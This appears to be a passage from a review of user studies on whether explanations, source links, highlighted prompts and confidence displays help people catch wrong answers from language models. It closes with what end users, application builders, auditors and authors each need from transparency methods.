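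On this account, an explanation helps if checking it takes less work than solving the problem. A route drawn through a difficult maze helps, for example, but a confident three-paragraph medical explanation may not, because the reader would have to check every statement.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues studied this with language models, using "explanation" to mean the supporting details a model writes with its answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it. They began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of those the participant ended up agreeing with it.

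In the main experiment, each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. In a pilot test, fewer than half the people had answered each question correctly without help. Participants saw prepared answers from a fictitious assistant called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

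The table shows how often participants accepted Theta's answers. The last column gives the recalculated share of correct decisions for a model that is right 80% of the time, assuming that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions, model right 50% of the time | Correct decisions, model right 80% of the time |
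|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Links increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links, as many chatbots do, removed most of that reduction, so people accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw only the answer. Links alone led to the most correct decisions with Theta, but the combination would do better with a model that is right 80% of the time.

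The acceptance rates themselves may not apply to everyday questions. Without other information, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were. Most of the links led to accurate pages even when Theta's answer was wrong, and links in real systems may be less reliable.

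Links can also affect trust even when nobody opens them. Some participants wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking sources. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of answers based on retrieved documents, found that sources raised trust more than any other factor tested, but only for factual or technical questions. Users' trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Some participants ignored explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

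People rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. The result still fits the maze studies, because a reader can notice a contradiction without opening another page.

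### Highlighted prompts and training examples

Few experiments have tested whether highlighting parts of a prompt helps people judge a language model's answer. *HoT* (2025) comes closest. In its method, the model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then marks the matching facts in its answer, and the interface highlights both. The model produces the marks itself, so the highlights are a kind of self-explanation, not the result of an attribution method such as a deletion test.

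In the user study, 63 students each checked ten responses to arithmetic or reading problems, with at most two minutes for each. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same responses without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per response | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
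| Overreliance | 45.2% | 27.8% |

Highlights made the students faster and more inclined to accept an answer. *HoT* estimates that highlights would still improve users' overall accuracy on real datasets, because models are usually right. These figures imply an improvement if the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

The study is fairly good evidence that highlights made errors harder to catch, but weak evidence that they helped with right answers. If the two groups were about the same size, the drop in rejected wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the improvement on right answers is less than one standard error.

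The researchers knew of no earlier study of how highlights in a model's written reasoning affect users' decisions. No published experiment seems to have tested whether measured scores, such as those from ContextCite, help people catch a language model's errors. Such scores might work better than highlights the model chooses, because they can direct a reader to a sentence the model misread, but they might work no better if people treat any highlight as a sign that the answer is well researched.

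Evidence on training examples is even scarcer. No published experiment seems to have tested whether users judge a language model's answer more accurately when they see the training documents that influenced it. Seeing those documents could also make their judgments less accurate. If a model learned a false claim from a web page, a user who saw that page might take it for independent confirmation.

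### Showing how uncertain the model is

An interface can also show how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model's answers convey its uncertainty to users. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

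Given one right and one wrong answer, GPT-3.5 assigned the right one a higher probability 75% of the time, and the other two models did so 75% and 78% of the time. People who had read the models' usual explanations ranked the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also generally overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions.

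Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording also had a strong effect on confidence, which was lowest when an answer began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's probabilities. They kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, so no group of participants used such a system throughout. In these responses, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

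However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most didn't know the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is mainly useful to people who can look the answer up or ask someone who knows, because the warning does not supply a better answer.

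A confidence display is also limited by the signal behind it. If a model is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help users find the errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes confidence that is accurate on average from confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. In its example, the signal separates them imperfectly, so cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also means discarding over half of the correct ones.

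Adding detail to the display does not necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links and search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw one of these displays:

- a single score for the whole answer
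- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

With word shading, people accepted 88.6% of right answers, up from 82.7%, and 57.3% of wrong answers, up from 51.7%. The diagram did not significantly change how often people agreed with the model, but it made them less confident in their own answers and less likely to check elsewhere. People who saw the diagram clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

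Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have seemed clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. Relying on the diagram instead would be a mistake if the scores were overconfident, as the researchers say such scores often are. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the word scores came from token probabilities while the other two displays used the model's stated confidence. The researchers defend this difference as reflecting how such systems work in practice.

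Simpler warnings may work as well as explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people worked on logic questions and numerical estimates. The experiment compared a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise evidence that disclaimers can be effective, and that the other two approaches reduce overreliance but often take more time and do not reliably help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

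### From short tasks to daily work

Kim and colleagues varied the explanations and links independently of the questions, and Villavicencio and colleagues assigned people to displays at random, so both studies provide good evidence that the displays changed people's decisions. It is less clear how large the effects would be for a doctor or lawyer who uses a chatbot every day.

Most of the participants were paid volunteers who spent a few minutes on questions that did not affect them. Half the sessions in Kim and colleagues' experiment lasted 15 minutes or less, and Theta gave no feedback on whether an answer was right. A doctor would know more about the subject and have more reason to check the answers, but would also be busy and might stop checking after a hundred good ones. Someone who uses a system for months can also learn which kinds of questions it gets wrong, which an experiment with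 eight questions cannot measure.

These studies also used older models, and in three of the experiments (those with Theta, highlights and medical questions) half the answers were wrong. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. People who rarely see a mistake could become less watchful, which would make overreliance worse than these experiments suggest.

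The NASA study came closest to professional work, but the researchers excluded anyone who knew the source papers well and suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft. They also discarded data from 12 of the 38 people who finished, some of whom had rushed or run into software delays. Detailed evidence might be more useful to a scientist who is checking a paper in their own field and will have to defend every sentence.

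### Four decisions and the methods that can inform them

Even a display that helped people reject wrong answers would not meet everyone's needs. Liao and Vaughan argued in 2023 that the right form of transparency depends on who needs it and why. The table lists a typical decision for each of four groups and a method that can inform it.

| Who | Decision | Partial method |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Whether to act on an answer | Opening the cited page, or changing a fact in the prompt and asking again |
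| Application builder | What to fix before release | Deletion tests on prompts, and retraining without groups of fine-tuning examples |
| Auditor | Whether a system breaks a rule | Repeated prompt edits across many cases |
| Author | Whether to license work, ask for payment or object | Text search in open training data, and retraining a small model without the author's or publisher's archive |

End users probably have little use for a list of influential training documents. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who used or built machine-learning systems at work. The users were generally not interested in training data, and one who was curious had no time to look into it. Their main difficulty was knowing when to trust the system. When the system makes a factual claim,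 a page that confirms or contradicts it helps users with this more directly than the model's training history.

The faults that application builders encounter are often in the training data. The developers in the interviews spent much of their time finding wrong labels, missing entries and outdated records, but none had heard of training-data attribution. Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 31 people with model-building experience, asking them to investigate errors in a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model with a tool that could show between one and ten relevant training examples. Participants clearly preferred to see ten, but had no clear preference between examples chosen for the effect of removing them, relabelling them or giving them more weight.

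This supports research on group influence, though neither task involved a language model. A builder who has fine-tuned a model on customer-service conversations could remove all the conversations from one source and retrain. Builders also decide what end users see, so before adding highlights or confidence scores, they should test whether these lead people to catch fewer wrong answers.

An auditor who needs to know whether a chatbot's loan advice depends on the applicant's nationality can change only the nationality in several hundred realistic prompts and compare the replies. A commercial application may combine several models with a search engine and filters, and Liao and Vaughan point out that a change to any of these can alter its behaviour. The auditor should therefore test the complete application and repeat the test after updates.

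Authors' needs depend on their motives, which Wührl and colleagues say include money, reputation, a following and the wish to advance a cause. Retraining a small model without an archive could help set the price of a licence for that archive. But payment does not bring an author readers, and a link in a chatbot's answer may not either. Wührl and colleagues cite reports of falling traffic to original sources, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link.

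Many authors also use chatbots to write, and have to judge whether publishing a passage would plagiarise someone. Where the training data is public, text matching can help them find copied wording, but not a borrowed plot or argument.
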